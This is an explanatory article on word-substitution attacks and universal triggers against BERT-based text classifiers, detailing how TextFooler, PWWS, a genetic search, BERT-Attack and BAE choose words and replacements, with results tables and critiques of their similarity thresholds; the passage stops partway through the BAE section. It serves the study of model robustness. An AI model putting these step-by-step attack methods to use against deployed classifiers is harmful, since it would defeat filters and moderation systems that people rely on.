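# Word-Substitution Attacks and Universal Triggers Against BERT-Style Language Models

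## Text classifiers and what counts as an adversarial example in language

Word-substitution attacks and universal triggers are two ways to make a text classifier give wrong answers. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories into world, sports, business and science. In a word-substitution attack, the attacker takes one text that the classifier labels correctly and swaps words in it, usually for near-synonyms, until the label changes. A universal trigger is one fixed phrase, often a meaningless one, that pushes the classifier towards a chosen label whatever text the attacker adds it to. Much of the research on both concerns BERT, a language model from Google, and models built on the same design.

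The papers that introduced these attacks report high success rates, but researchers disagree about what those rates show. One possibility is that BERT-style models rely on individual words and accidental patterns in their training data, so small changes to the text can cause errors. Another is that the attacks' rules for permissible changes are so loose that the altered text often has a different meaning, in which case a new label may be reasonable. These explanations can both be partly true. Judging how much each one accounts for requires some knowledge of how such a classifier computes a label and a clear rule for when a changed label counts as a mistake.

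### How BERT turns a text into a label

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network in two sizes. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, the numbers set during training.

BERT's input consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "flightless" is split into two, "flight" and "less". Each token has an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, to which the model adds numbers that encode the token's position and which of two sentences it belongs to. The lists then pass through the model's 12 layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list from the lists of all the other tokens, on both sides, so the final numbers for a word depend on the sentence around it.

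BERT is trained in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with no human labels. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict each of them from its surroundings. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random word, which might turn "my dog is hairy" into "my dog is apple", and left the other 10% unchanged. They mixed the cases because blanks never occur in the texts of the second stage. A model trained this way is called a masked language model, and some attackers have since used its predictions to pick replacement words. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the source, which was true for half of the training pairs.

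The second stage, fine-tuning, makes a classifier of it. A special token stands at the front of every input, and its final list of 768 numbers, called C, serves as a summary of the whole text. Fine-tuning adds one new layer on top, with a row of 768 weights w_k for each possible label k. Multiplying C by a label's row gives that label a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

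p_k = exp(w_k · C) / Σ_j exp(w_j · C)

These are the confidence scores, and the label with the highest one is the prediction. For a positive-or-negative classifier, the new layer holds 1,536 numbers, although fine-tuning also adjusts the other 110 million. Fine-tuning takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, according to BERT's developers. BERT-base correctly labelled 93.5% of the test sentences in SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences.

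Both kinds of training use gradients. A loss function measures the error on each example. For a classifier, the loss is −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct label. It is near zero when p is near one and grows as p falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, calculate the gradient with respect to the input, and use it to look for a change to the input that raises the loss.

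### From images to words

That is how the term "adversarial example" arose, in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f output a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that, for every network studied and every image tried, a change that was hard to see could make the network misclassify the image. Random distortion heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while the networks misclassified every digit altered on purpose. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different structure or different training data, an effect known as transfer.

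Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to dating the field from this work. Dalvi and colleagues had shown in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email would get it past a simple filter. Attacks on text therefore came first, and their standard was looser, since the changes could be noticeable as long as the recipient could still read the advertisement.

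An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter, but no change to a word is that small, and a reader can see any replacement. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, point out that the usual image methods fail on text because words are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. An attacker can work with the embeddings, which are continuous, but shifting every word to a close neighbour produces sentences that look odd to any reader. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, note that an altered embedding may also match no word in the vocabulary.

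Text also lacks the simple limit on changes that works for images. Image researchers can cap the change to each pixel at a small ε and assume that every image within the cap still shows the same thing. A similar cap doesn't work for sentences, because a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. According to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), the usual requirement is instead that the meaning stay the same even though the change is noticeable, which is much harder to check than the size of a pixel change.

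### A definition with conditions attached

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a compact version of the definition. For a classifier F and an original text x, an altered text x_adv is a valid adversarial example if

F(x_adv) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x_adv, x) ≥ ε

where Sim is some measure of similarity and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. The first half is easy to test. Nearly all the argument in this field is about the second.

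Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, split that second half into parts. In their version, the attacker starts with a text that the model classifies correctly and alters it to achieve a goal while meeting every one of a list of yes-or-no constraints, C₁ to Cₙ. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack); with only two labels, these are the same. Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate them by spoiling a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

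- Semantics: the text must keep its meaning. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" does not.
- Grammaticality: the change must not bring in grammatical errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the two texts must stay close letter by letter. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" is too many edits away.
- Non-suspicion: a reader should not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but nobody would take it for Shakespeare, who never used "gonna".

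An attack's purpose determines which of these constraints it must meet. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker has to keep the grammar correct, while someone distributing a pirated document does not need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know the file has been altered and do not mind.

An attack program may try hundreds of candidate texts for a single input, too many for a person to check, so attackers use automatic measures instead. To compare the meanings of two texts, they commonly use a sentence similarity score. A separate model, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. To compare single words, attackers often measure the distance between counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together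 and push antonyms apart. Attackers must choose a threshold for each measure, and a looser threshold lets more candidates through, which makes the attack look stronger.

### When meaning and label come apart

The semantics constraint is mostly meant to preserve the correct label. If the altered text means the same as the original, the correct label should be the same too, so a model whose prediction changes has made an error. This usually holds, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. When the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label.

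More often, a substitution changes the meaning only slightly, but enough to change the correct answer. In natural language inference (NLI), a model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Jin and colleagues give the example of the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". If "girl" replaces "kid" in the hypothesis, the correct answer becomes neutral, since the child might be a boy. The two words are close in meaning and the sentence still reads well. A model that switches to "neutral" is correct, but an attack whose similarity check accepts "girl" would count the switch as a success.

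A word substitution can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Suppose a review calls a film a tedious thriller about a stolen painting, and "painting" is replaced with "necklace". The review now describes a different plot but is just as negative. If a sentiment classifier flips to "positive", it has made a real error, even though the substitution would fail a strict test that meaning stay the same.

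Altered text can be judged by two standards. Meaning preservation requires that it mean the same thing as the original, while label preservation requires only that the correct answer stay the same. A study can meet the second standard more comfortably than the first, as one by Alzantot and colleagues did. They showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses gave the original sentiment. When the volunteers compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), their average rating was 2.23. The researchers call that difference small, but the midpoint of the scale is 2.5.

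An adversarial example shows that a model has made a mistake only if the edit preserves the correct label, and edits are most likely to change that label in natural language inference (NLI). *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that universal triggers in NLI also change the meaning of the text they are added to, so the model's prediction can still be correct.

### What the attacker knows

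Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In work on text, access to the parameters matters most, because it lets the attacker compute gradients. White-box access is a strong assumption that researchers make to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit texts and read the outputs. Gray-box settings fall between the two. For example, the attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters. An attacker without access to the target can also craft the altered text against their own model and rely on transfer, meaning that the same text also fools the target.

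"Black-box" attackers can have different amounts of information. Alzantot and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both assume that the target returns its confidence scores along with its label. The scores help a lot because they let the attacker see that a swap has lowered the model's confidence from, say, 0.98 to 0.71, even if the label stays the same. A service that returned only the label would not reveal this progress. Biggio and Roli add that any attacker knows what task the system performs, and therefore roughly what data it was trained on.

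In all of these settings, the attacker leaves the model unchanged. A universal trigger exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the model or its training data.

### Datasets and measures

Studies in this area use the same few public datasets. The sizes and lengths below come from Jin and colleagues, except those for SST-2 and SQuAD, which come from Devlin and colleagues.

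| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | film reviews, one sentence each, positive or negative | 9,000 | 20 |
| SST (two-label version, SST-2) | sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 67,000 | not given |
| IMDB | whole film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp | reviews with 1–2 stars (negative) or 4–5 stars (positive) | 560,000 | 152 |
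| AG News | news items in four topics | 120,000 | 43 |
| SNLI | NLI on sentences derived from image captions | 570,000 | 8 |
| MultiNLI | NLI on speech, fiction, government reports and other genres | 433,000 | 11 |
| SQuAD | finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage | 100,000 question–answer pairs | not given |

The number of words an attacker can change without altering much of a text depends on the text's length. Changing ten words of an IMDB review can alter as little as 5% of it, while changing one word of an eight-word SNLI hypothesis alters 12.5%.

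Four measures describe an attack's results. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the attack finds an altered text that changes the prediction and meets the attack's constraints. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy once every successful alteration is in place. The share of words changed roughly indicates how much the text was damaged, and the number of queries is how many times the attacker queries the model.

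If the attacker tries only inputs that the model classified correctly, accuracy under attack and attack success rate can each be calculated from the other, given the model's original accuracy. TextFooler, the near-synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%. Dividing that 74.5-point drop by 86.0 gives a success rate of 86.6%, the same figure that Morris and colleagues report for this attack and dataset. TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words, or about three in a 20-word review. It needed 166 queries per review, which is trivial for a script but impractical for a person typing variants into a web form.

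## TextFooler: replacing important words with near-synonyms

A word-substitution attack needs a way to choose which words to replace and a source of replacements. Two attacks that came shortly before TextFooler handled these two needs differently, and their inventors tested both attacks on networks older and smaller than BERT.

Alzantot and colleagues generated adversarial texts with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. To make a swap, the algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and looks up its eight nearest neighbours. It uses a separate language model to keep the four that best fit the context, then inserts the one that most raises the target model's confidence in the wrong label. The first generation consists of sixty variants of the text, each with one swap. If none of them fools the model,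 the algorithm carries the best one over and fills the rest of the next generation with children. Each child takes every word at random from one of two parents and then undergoes one more swap. More successful variants are more likely to become parents. If no variant succeeds, the attack stops after 20 generations.

For film reviews, the attack targeted an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word. The genetic search flipped the prediction for 97% of the IMDB reviews, which the researchers had limited to 100 words, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Making the same kind of swap greedily, without a population, flipped only 52%. One reviewer complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", made two milder swaps elsewhere, and turned a negative prediction with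 78.0% confidence into a positive one. A change of meaning probably doesn't explain that error. Researchers still use the genetic approach. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) applies a similar search, guided by word embeddings, to several pre-trained models.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, ranked the words instead of picking them at random. Their attack, PWWS, takes replacements from WordNet, a large database of English words and their synonyms. For each word it finds the synonym that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and records the size of that drop, ΔP_i. It also measures the word's saliency S_i, the drop in confidence when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. A softmax turns the saliencies of all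 the words into weights, and each word's priority is

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

A word therefore comes early if it matters to the prediction and has a damaging synonym. PWWS swaps words in this order until the label changes. On IMDB, it cut the accuracy of a convolutional network, which scans a text in short runs of words, from 86.55% to 5.50% while changing 3.81% of the words. On AG News, which has four topics, accuracy fell only from 90.56% to 56.72%, even though the attack changed 16.76% of the words.

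PWWS also replaces names, places and other named entities with the most frequent entity of the same type in texts with other labels. This rule can change a text's meaning. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the model reclassifies a negative review as positive after a single substitution puts a 7 into the reviewer's rating of 1/10. Because 7 is not a synonym for what it replaced, the swap presumably came from the named-entity rule, and it altered evidence that a sentiment classifier should use. TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, omits the rule from its version of PWWS because the rule requires the whole labelled dataset in advance.

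### Ranking the words

TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, also ranks words, but it measures importance by deleting them. Take a text X that the model correctly gives the label Y, and write F_Y(X) for the model's confidence in Y. Let X∖w be the same text with the word w deleted. If the model still predicts Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the loss of confidence:

I_w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

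If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Ȳ, TextFooler adds the confidence that the new label has gained:

I_w = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

Suppose a classifier is 0.98 confident that "A warm and moving film about a boy and his dog" is positive. If deleting "moving" lowers its confidence to 0.60, the importance of "moving" is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. Deleting "wonderful" from "Simply wonderful" might lower the confidence in "positive" from 0.98 to 0.30 and raise the confidence in "negative" from 0.02 to 0.70. Because the prediction flips, the importance of "wonderful" is the drop plus the rise, 0.68 + 0.68 = 1.36.

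With two labels, the extra term doesn't change the order of the words. One label gains whatever the other loses, and a deletion that flips the prediction always lowers confidence in the original label more than one that doesn't. With more labels, the term can change the order. Suppose a classifier gives a news item 0.50 for business and 0.30 for science. Deleting one word lowers business to 0.40 and raises science to 0.45, so the word's importance is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. Deleting another word lowers business to 0.34, but the rest of the confidence is spread over the other topics and business stays ahead, so that word's importance is 0.16. The first word ranks higher, even though deleting it lowered business less, because its deletion made science the top label.

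TextFooler then removes common function words, such as "the", "when" and "none", from the ranking. Jin and colleagues exclude these stop words to avoid making the sentence ungrammatical. The stop-word list in TextAttack, which comes from the program that Jin and colleagues released, also contains "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot reverse a sentence's meaning simply by replacing its negation.

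### Choosing the replacements

Starting from the most important word, TextFooler goes through the same steps for each word in turn:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings and drops those whose cosine similarity to the original word is below a threshold.
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and computes a sentence similarity score. If the score is below a second threshold, it drops the candidate.
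4. It submits each surviving version to the target model. If any version changes the prediction, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original text and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence in Y the most, provided that at least one lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

The attack fails if TextFooler reaches the end of the ranking without changing the prediction. The search is greedy because it never revises an earlier swap, which also keeps the amount of computation low.

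In the example of the boy and his dog, the candidates for "moving" might include "touching", which leaves the confidence at 0.95, and "shifting", which lowers it to 0.66. If both pass the checks, TextFooler keeps "shifting". It then replaces "warm" with "tepid", which flips the prediction, so "A tepid and shifting film about a boy and his dog" would count as a successful attack. Until the final swap, the similarity checks only decide which candidates are allowed, and TextFooler picks the allowed candidate that lowers the confidence most. A word with a different meaning will often lower it more than a true synonym. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, found that TextFooler and three similar attacks tend to choose replacements with low word similarity.

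*TextAttack* (2020), which introduced the library of that name, shows TextFooler changing a BERT classifier's prediction for a text by replacing "perfect" with "spotless".

### The thresholds in the paper and in the program

The paper and the released software use different thresholds for what counts as a near-synonym. Jin and colleagues give the word-similarity threshold as 0.7 and say that this value balances variety against similarity of meaning. Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both describe it as 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the released program and some tests of it point to 0.5 rather than the paper's 0.7. The looser value admits many more candidates, so anyone who reads only the paper will think the attack is stricter than the program others have been running.

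According to another comment in the library, the original program's sentence check measured the angle between the two sentence embeddings but did not divide it by π. The intended rule was that 1 minus the angle divided by π should be at least 0.5, which would have admitted any pair of embeddings at a right angle or less and so restricted very little. Without the division, the angle can be at most 0.5 radians, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least about 0.878, so the check was much stricter than intended.

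In other respects TextAttack's version of the check is lenient:

- It compares each new text with the text left by the previous swap, as in the published algorithm, so a series of small changes can carry the text a long way from the original.
- It looks at a window of 15 words and skips texts shorter than that.
- The part-of-speech filter, despite its name, allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

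Skipping short texts would have a large effect on natural language inference, where the attack changes only the hypothesis and the average SNLI hypothesis has eight words. If the original program also skipped them, most SNLI attacks ran with no sentence check. The reported scores are consistent with this. Altered SNLI texts for BERT have an average similarity of 0.45, which is below the cut-off of 0.5 if Jin and colleagues computed it with the same undivided angle. The averages for the other datasets are all above 0.5.

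### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT-base on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. In addition to the datasets described in the previous section, they used a collection of news articles labelled real or fake. These articles average 885 words.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
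| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 |

On all of these, BERT's accuracy fell well below that of random guessing, which would score 50% on the reviews and the fake-news articles, 25% on AG News and about 33% on SNLI. This is possible because the attacker works on each text separately and stops as soon as the model is wrong. On MultiNLI, accuracy similarly fell from 85.1% to 9.6% on one of the two development sets and from 82.1% to 8.3% on the other.

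TextFooler changes much more of the text in some datasets than in others. An 18.5% change to an eight-word hypothesis is one or two words. In IMDB, 6.1% of 215 words is about 13, spread over a long review. The attack is least impressive on AG News, where changing 22.0% of a 43-word item means replacing nine or ten words, possibly including most of the words that carry the topic. Misclassifying a news story after that many substitutions is a less serious failure than misclassifying a text because of the word "spotless".

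The number of queries grows almost linearly with text length, at two to eight queries per word. Ranking the words takes one query each, and the rest are used to test candidate replacements.

On the fake-news dataset, Jin and colleagues noticed that it was easy to alter a real article so that the model called it fake, but much harder to pass off a fake article as real. Somebody spreading false stories would want to do the latter, so the overall accuracy of 19.3% probably overstates how useful the attack would be to them.

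### Comparison with older models and attacks

The same attack reduced the accuracy of two older networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM, to nearly zero. WordCNN is a convolutional network that processes runs of three to five words, and WordLSTM processes the text word by word in both directions. Both start with a fixed embedding for each word, whereas BERT computes each word's embedding from its context.

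| Dataset | WordCNN after attack (%) | WordLSTM after attack (%) | BERT after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.5 |
| IMDB | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.6 |
| Yelp | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 1.5 | 3.8 | 12.5 |

BERT kept between 4 and 14 points more accuracy than the older models, and attacking it took more word changes and queries. On IMDB, TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words and used 524 queries per review against WordCNN, compared with 6.1% and 1,134 against BERT. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. SNLI is an exception. BERT started with higher accuracy than ESIM, an older network built for NLI (89.4% to 86.5%), but ended with lower accuracy after the attack (4.0% to 5.1%). Pre-training on billions of words seems to have given BERT some protection against synonym swaps, though much less than its accuracy on ordinary text would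 suggest.

Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with the published results of the genetic attack. On an LSTM trained on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, against 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. On SNLI, the success rates were 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack. The SNLI comparison favors TextFooler, though, because Alzantot and colleagues required their attack to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, and counted it as a failure if it changed more than a quarter of the words. TextFooler succeeds with any wrong label and has no such cap. When Morris and colleagues later ran both searches under identical constraints, the genetic one succeeded slightly more often but used over 40 times as many queries.

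### Which parts of the attack matter

To measure how much the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues had TextFooler pick words at random while changing the same share of words. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on MR (versus 11.5% with the ranking), 80.8% on AG News (versus 12.5%) and 59.2% on SNLI (versus 4.0%).

BERT evidently tolerates the replacement of most words in a sentence, even when TextFooler chooses the most damaging candidate for each. Its predictions depend heavily on a few words, and the attack works by finding them. Jin and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that BERT picks up on statistical cues in individual words. That is plausible, but relying on a few words isn't necessarily a fault. A couple of adjectives often convey the whole verdict of a short film review, and a human reader would need them too. Whether BERT is at fault depends on whether the replacements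 preserved that verdict.

The random version also lowered BERT's accuracy by 17.7 points on MR and 30.2 on SNLI, where a single swap affects a large part of the sentence.

A second experiment removed the sentence similarity check, which made the attack a little stronger but the substitutions worse. Accuracy on MR dropped to 6.2%, compared with 11.5% with the check, and the average similarity of the altered texts fell from 0.65 to 0.58. For example, in "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off. For computer-animated faces that a reviewer called "expressive", it chose "affective" with the check, which is an odd word for a face but still an adjective about feeling, and "diction" without it.

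On SNLI, removing the check only lowered accuracy from 4.0% to 3.6% and similarity from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues say that the Universal Sentence Encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 words. A simpler explanation is that the check seldom ran, since the TextAttack version has a rule that skips short texts. Under either explanation, the check did very little to prevent sentence-level changes of meaning on SNLI.

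### Transfer between models

Most of the altered film reviews fooled only the model that TextFooler had targeted. Jin and colleagues tested IMDB reviews that had fooled one model on the others. WordCNN correctly labelled 84.1% of the reviews made against BERT, and WordLSTM 85.1%. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of those made against WordCNN, almost the same as its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an independent comparison of several attacks, rated TextFooler the best overall but found that its examples transferred worst to other models.

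TextFooler stops at the first swap that changes the target model's prediction, so the finished text has often only just crossed that model's boundary between labels and may not fool other models. An attacker who cannot query the target would therefore get little from the method.

Transfer was higher on SNLI. ESIM, whose usual accuracy is 86.5%, gave the original label to only 54.6% of the texts made against BERT. InferSent, another older NLI network, did so for 58.2%. Jin and colleagues say that texts made against BERT transfer better than the rest, but their figures barely support this. InferSent, for example, did worse on texts made against ESIM (49.4%) than on those made against BERT.

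These results give some evidence on whether the attack exposes model errors or changes what the texts mean. If the substitutions had turned positive IMDB reviews into negative ones, other classifiers should have changed their predictions too, but two simpler networks mostly still identified the original sentiment. This suggests that many of the reviews BERT got wrong were BERT's mistakes. The evidence on SNLI is more ambiguous. Models could agree on a new label because they share a weakness or because the substitution made that label correct.

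### What the first human judges said

Jin and colleagues had people assess 100 altered MR sentences from an attack on WordLSTM and 100 altered SNLI sentences from an attack on BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers completed each task.

| Measure | MR (attack on WordLSTM) | SNLI (attack on BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
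| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For the last row, the judges labeled each altered sentence as similar to its original (scored as 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

One of the printed MR examples fairly illustrates what the judges saw. The original says that the characters, "cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". "Engineered" is less insulting than "contrived", so the new sentence loses some of the criticism, but it is still clearly negative, and the classifier was wrong to label it positive.

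The choice of samples limits what the study shows about BERT. The judges saw no film reviews altered to fool BERT, and on MR TextFooler changed more words in those reviews than in the ones made to fool WordLSTM (16.7% against 14.9%). The judges did see attacks on BERT for SNLI, where the labels of the original and altered sentences differed in 15% of cases. Some of those differences may be ordinary disagreement over hard sentences, since two people won't always label even an unaltered pair the same way. In other cases, the substitution probably changed the correct answer, which would make BERT's new prediction right even though the attack counted as a success.

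The similarity scores also depend on how the question was asked. Raters compared two whole sentences that shared most of their words and chose from three options, which made "similar" an easy answer. Later studies that asked directly whether the changes preserved the meaning got much lower ratings.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge three kinds of error in their altered texts. The most basic comes from words with several senses. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify", which is close to "show" only in the sense of giving evidence. The embedding stores a single list of numbers for each word, regardless of which sense the word has in a sentence.

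Grammatical errors are also frequent. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". The part-of-speech filter should catch such a swap, but "biking" can be a noun or a verb, and the filter in TextAttack's version would accept a noun in place of a verb anyway.

The remaining kind is a shift in content, such as changing "kid" to "girl", which matters in NLI but not in classifying the sentiment of a film review. Jin and colleagues suggest that future work could filter out the grammatical errors with carefully designed rules. They propose no such rules for shifts in content, and those rules would have to depend on the task as well as the words.

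## BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE: letting a language model choose the replacements

TextFooler's synonym list ignores context, so the attack may replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor". Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) give this example in *BAE* and propose taking replacements from a masked language model instead, which is more likely to suggest "terrible". Two other attacks from 2020, BERT-Attack and CLARE, work the same way.

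A word that fits a sentence can still reverse its meaning. Given "the film was ___", a well-trained language model should rank both "good" and "bad" highly, because both often fill that gap in its training texts and the visible words don't show whether the reviewer liked the film. The model's task is only to guess a plausible word, so all three attacks need a separate check on meaning. They differ a lot in how strict that check is.

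### BERT-Attack

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) uses a pre-trained BERT to attack classifiers fine-tuned from BERT. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, but it replaces each word with `[MASK]` instead of deleting it, and measures the drop in the target model's logit for the correct label.

BERT-Attack finds replacements by feeding BERT the original text with no words masked and taking the K most likely words at each position. Li, Ma and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" is masked, "dog" is an equally good guess, but leaving "cat" visible shifts the predictions towards related words. BERT can make predictions for visible words because its pre-training included predicting some of them. This approach also saves computation, since one pass through BERT supplies candidates for the whole text. BERT-Attack took 16.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared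 with 42.4 for TextFooler.

The attack then discards stop words and, in sentiment tasks only, antonyms listed in a dictionary. It tries the remaining candidates in a greedy search like TextFooler's, except that it stops at the first one that changes the prediction.

Words that BERT splits into several tokens need an extra step, because BERT predicts each token separately. With K candidates per token, a word of t tokens has K^t combinations. When K is 48, that is 2,304 combinations for two tokens and 110,592 for three. BERT-Attack joins each combination into a word and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. When Li, Ma and colleagues skipped split words, the attack was slightly weaker, leaving BERT with 7.1% accuracy on Yelp instead of 5.1%.

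Hauser and colleagues describe BERT-Attack as trying 48 candidates per word, requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.2, and changing at most 40% of the words. The 0.2 comes from the software library TextAttack, whose code comments cite correspondence with one of the attack's creators. In the original experiments, the creators filtered out dissimilar texts only after generating them, with thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI. TextAttack's developers chose 0.2 for all datasets. That excludes very little, because even the altered SNLI hypotheses, the least similar texts in the original results, average 0.40. Another library, OpenAttack, uses 36 candidates per word by default instead of 48.

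Li, Ma and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler on fine-tuned BERT models. The figures below for the two NLI datasets come from attacks on the hypothesis.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | After BERT-Attack (%) | After TextFooler (%) | Words changed by BERT-Attack (%) | Words changed by TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 12.8 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
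| AG News | 94.2 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 22.0 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 85.1 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 15.2 |

BERT-Attack and TextFooler reduce accuracy by similar amounts, but BERT-Attack changes far fewer words. In a 157-word Yelp review, it replaces about six words, while TextFooler replaces about 20. Li, Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that their changes are harder to notice. It could also mean that each replacement changes the meaning more, since one antonym can affect the model's prediction as much as several near-synonyms.

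Their printed examples include some clear model errors. One classifier relabelled a hostile review of a Jane Austen adaptation as positive when "story" became "plot". Other examples are harder to judge, such as one where the dataset labels the premise "Some rooms have balconies" as contradicting the hypothesis that all of them do, and BERT switched to "neutral" when "some" became "many". Strictly speaking, neither premise rules out that all the rooms have balconies, so "neutral" is a defensible answer to both.

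For the human evaluation, three people labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of IMDB and MultiNLI. Their majority label was correct for 91% of the original film reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MultiNLI, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Li, Ma and colleagues say that premise and hypothesis share many words, so changing those words makes the pair hard for people to judge. But if people can no longer identify the dataset's label, BERT's failure to do so is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. The researchers also used their loosest similarity threshold and no antonym filter on MultiNLI. They acknowledge that the candidate replacements can be antonyms or unrelated words.

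### BAE: inserting words as well as replacing them

BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan, ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, and then replaces words, inserts new ones beside them, or does both. To replace a word, it masks the word and uses BERT to fill the gap. To insert one, it adds a mask to the left or right of an existing word and uses BERT to fill that. In both cases, it takes BERT's 50 most likely words and removes stop words, antonyms (in sentiment tasks) and any word that leaves the sentence similarity below 0.8. A replacement must also be the same part of speech as the original. The rest of the search follows TextFooler's.

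Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions of the attack on a fine-tuned BERT. "Either" means the attack chooses between replacing and inserting at each word, and "both" means it replaces the word and then inserts another beside it.

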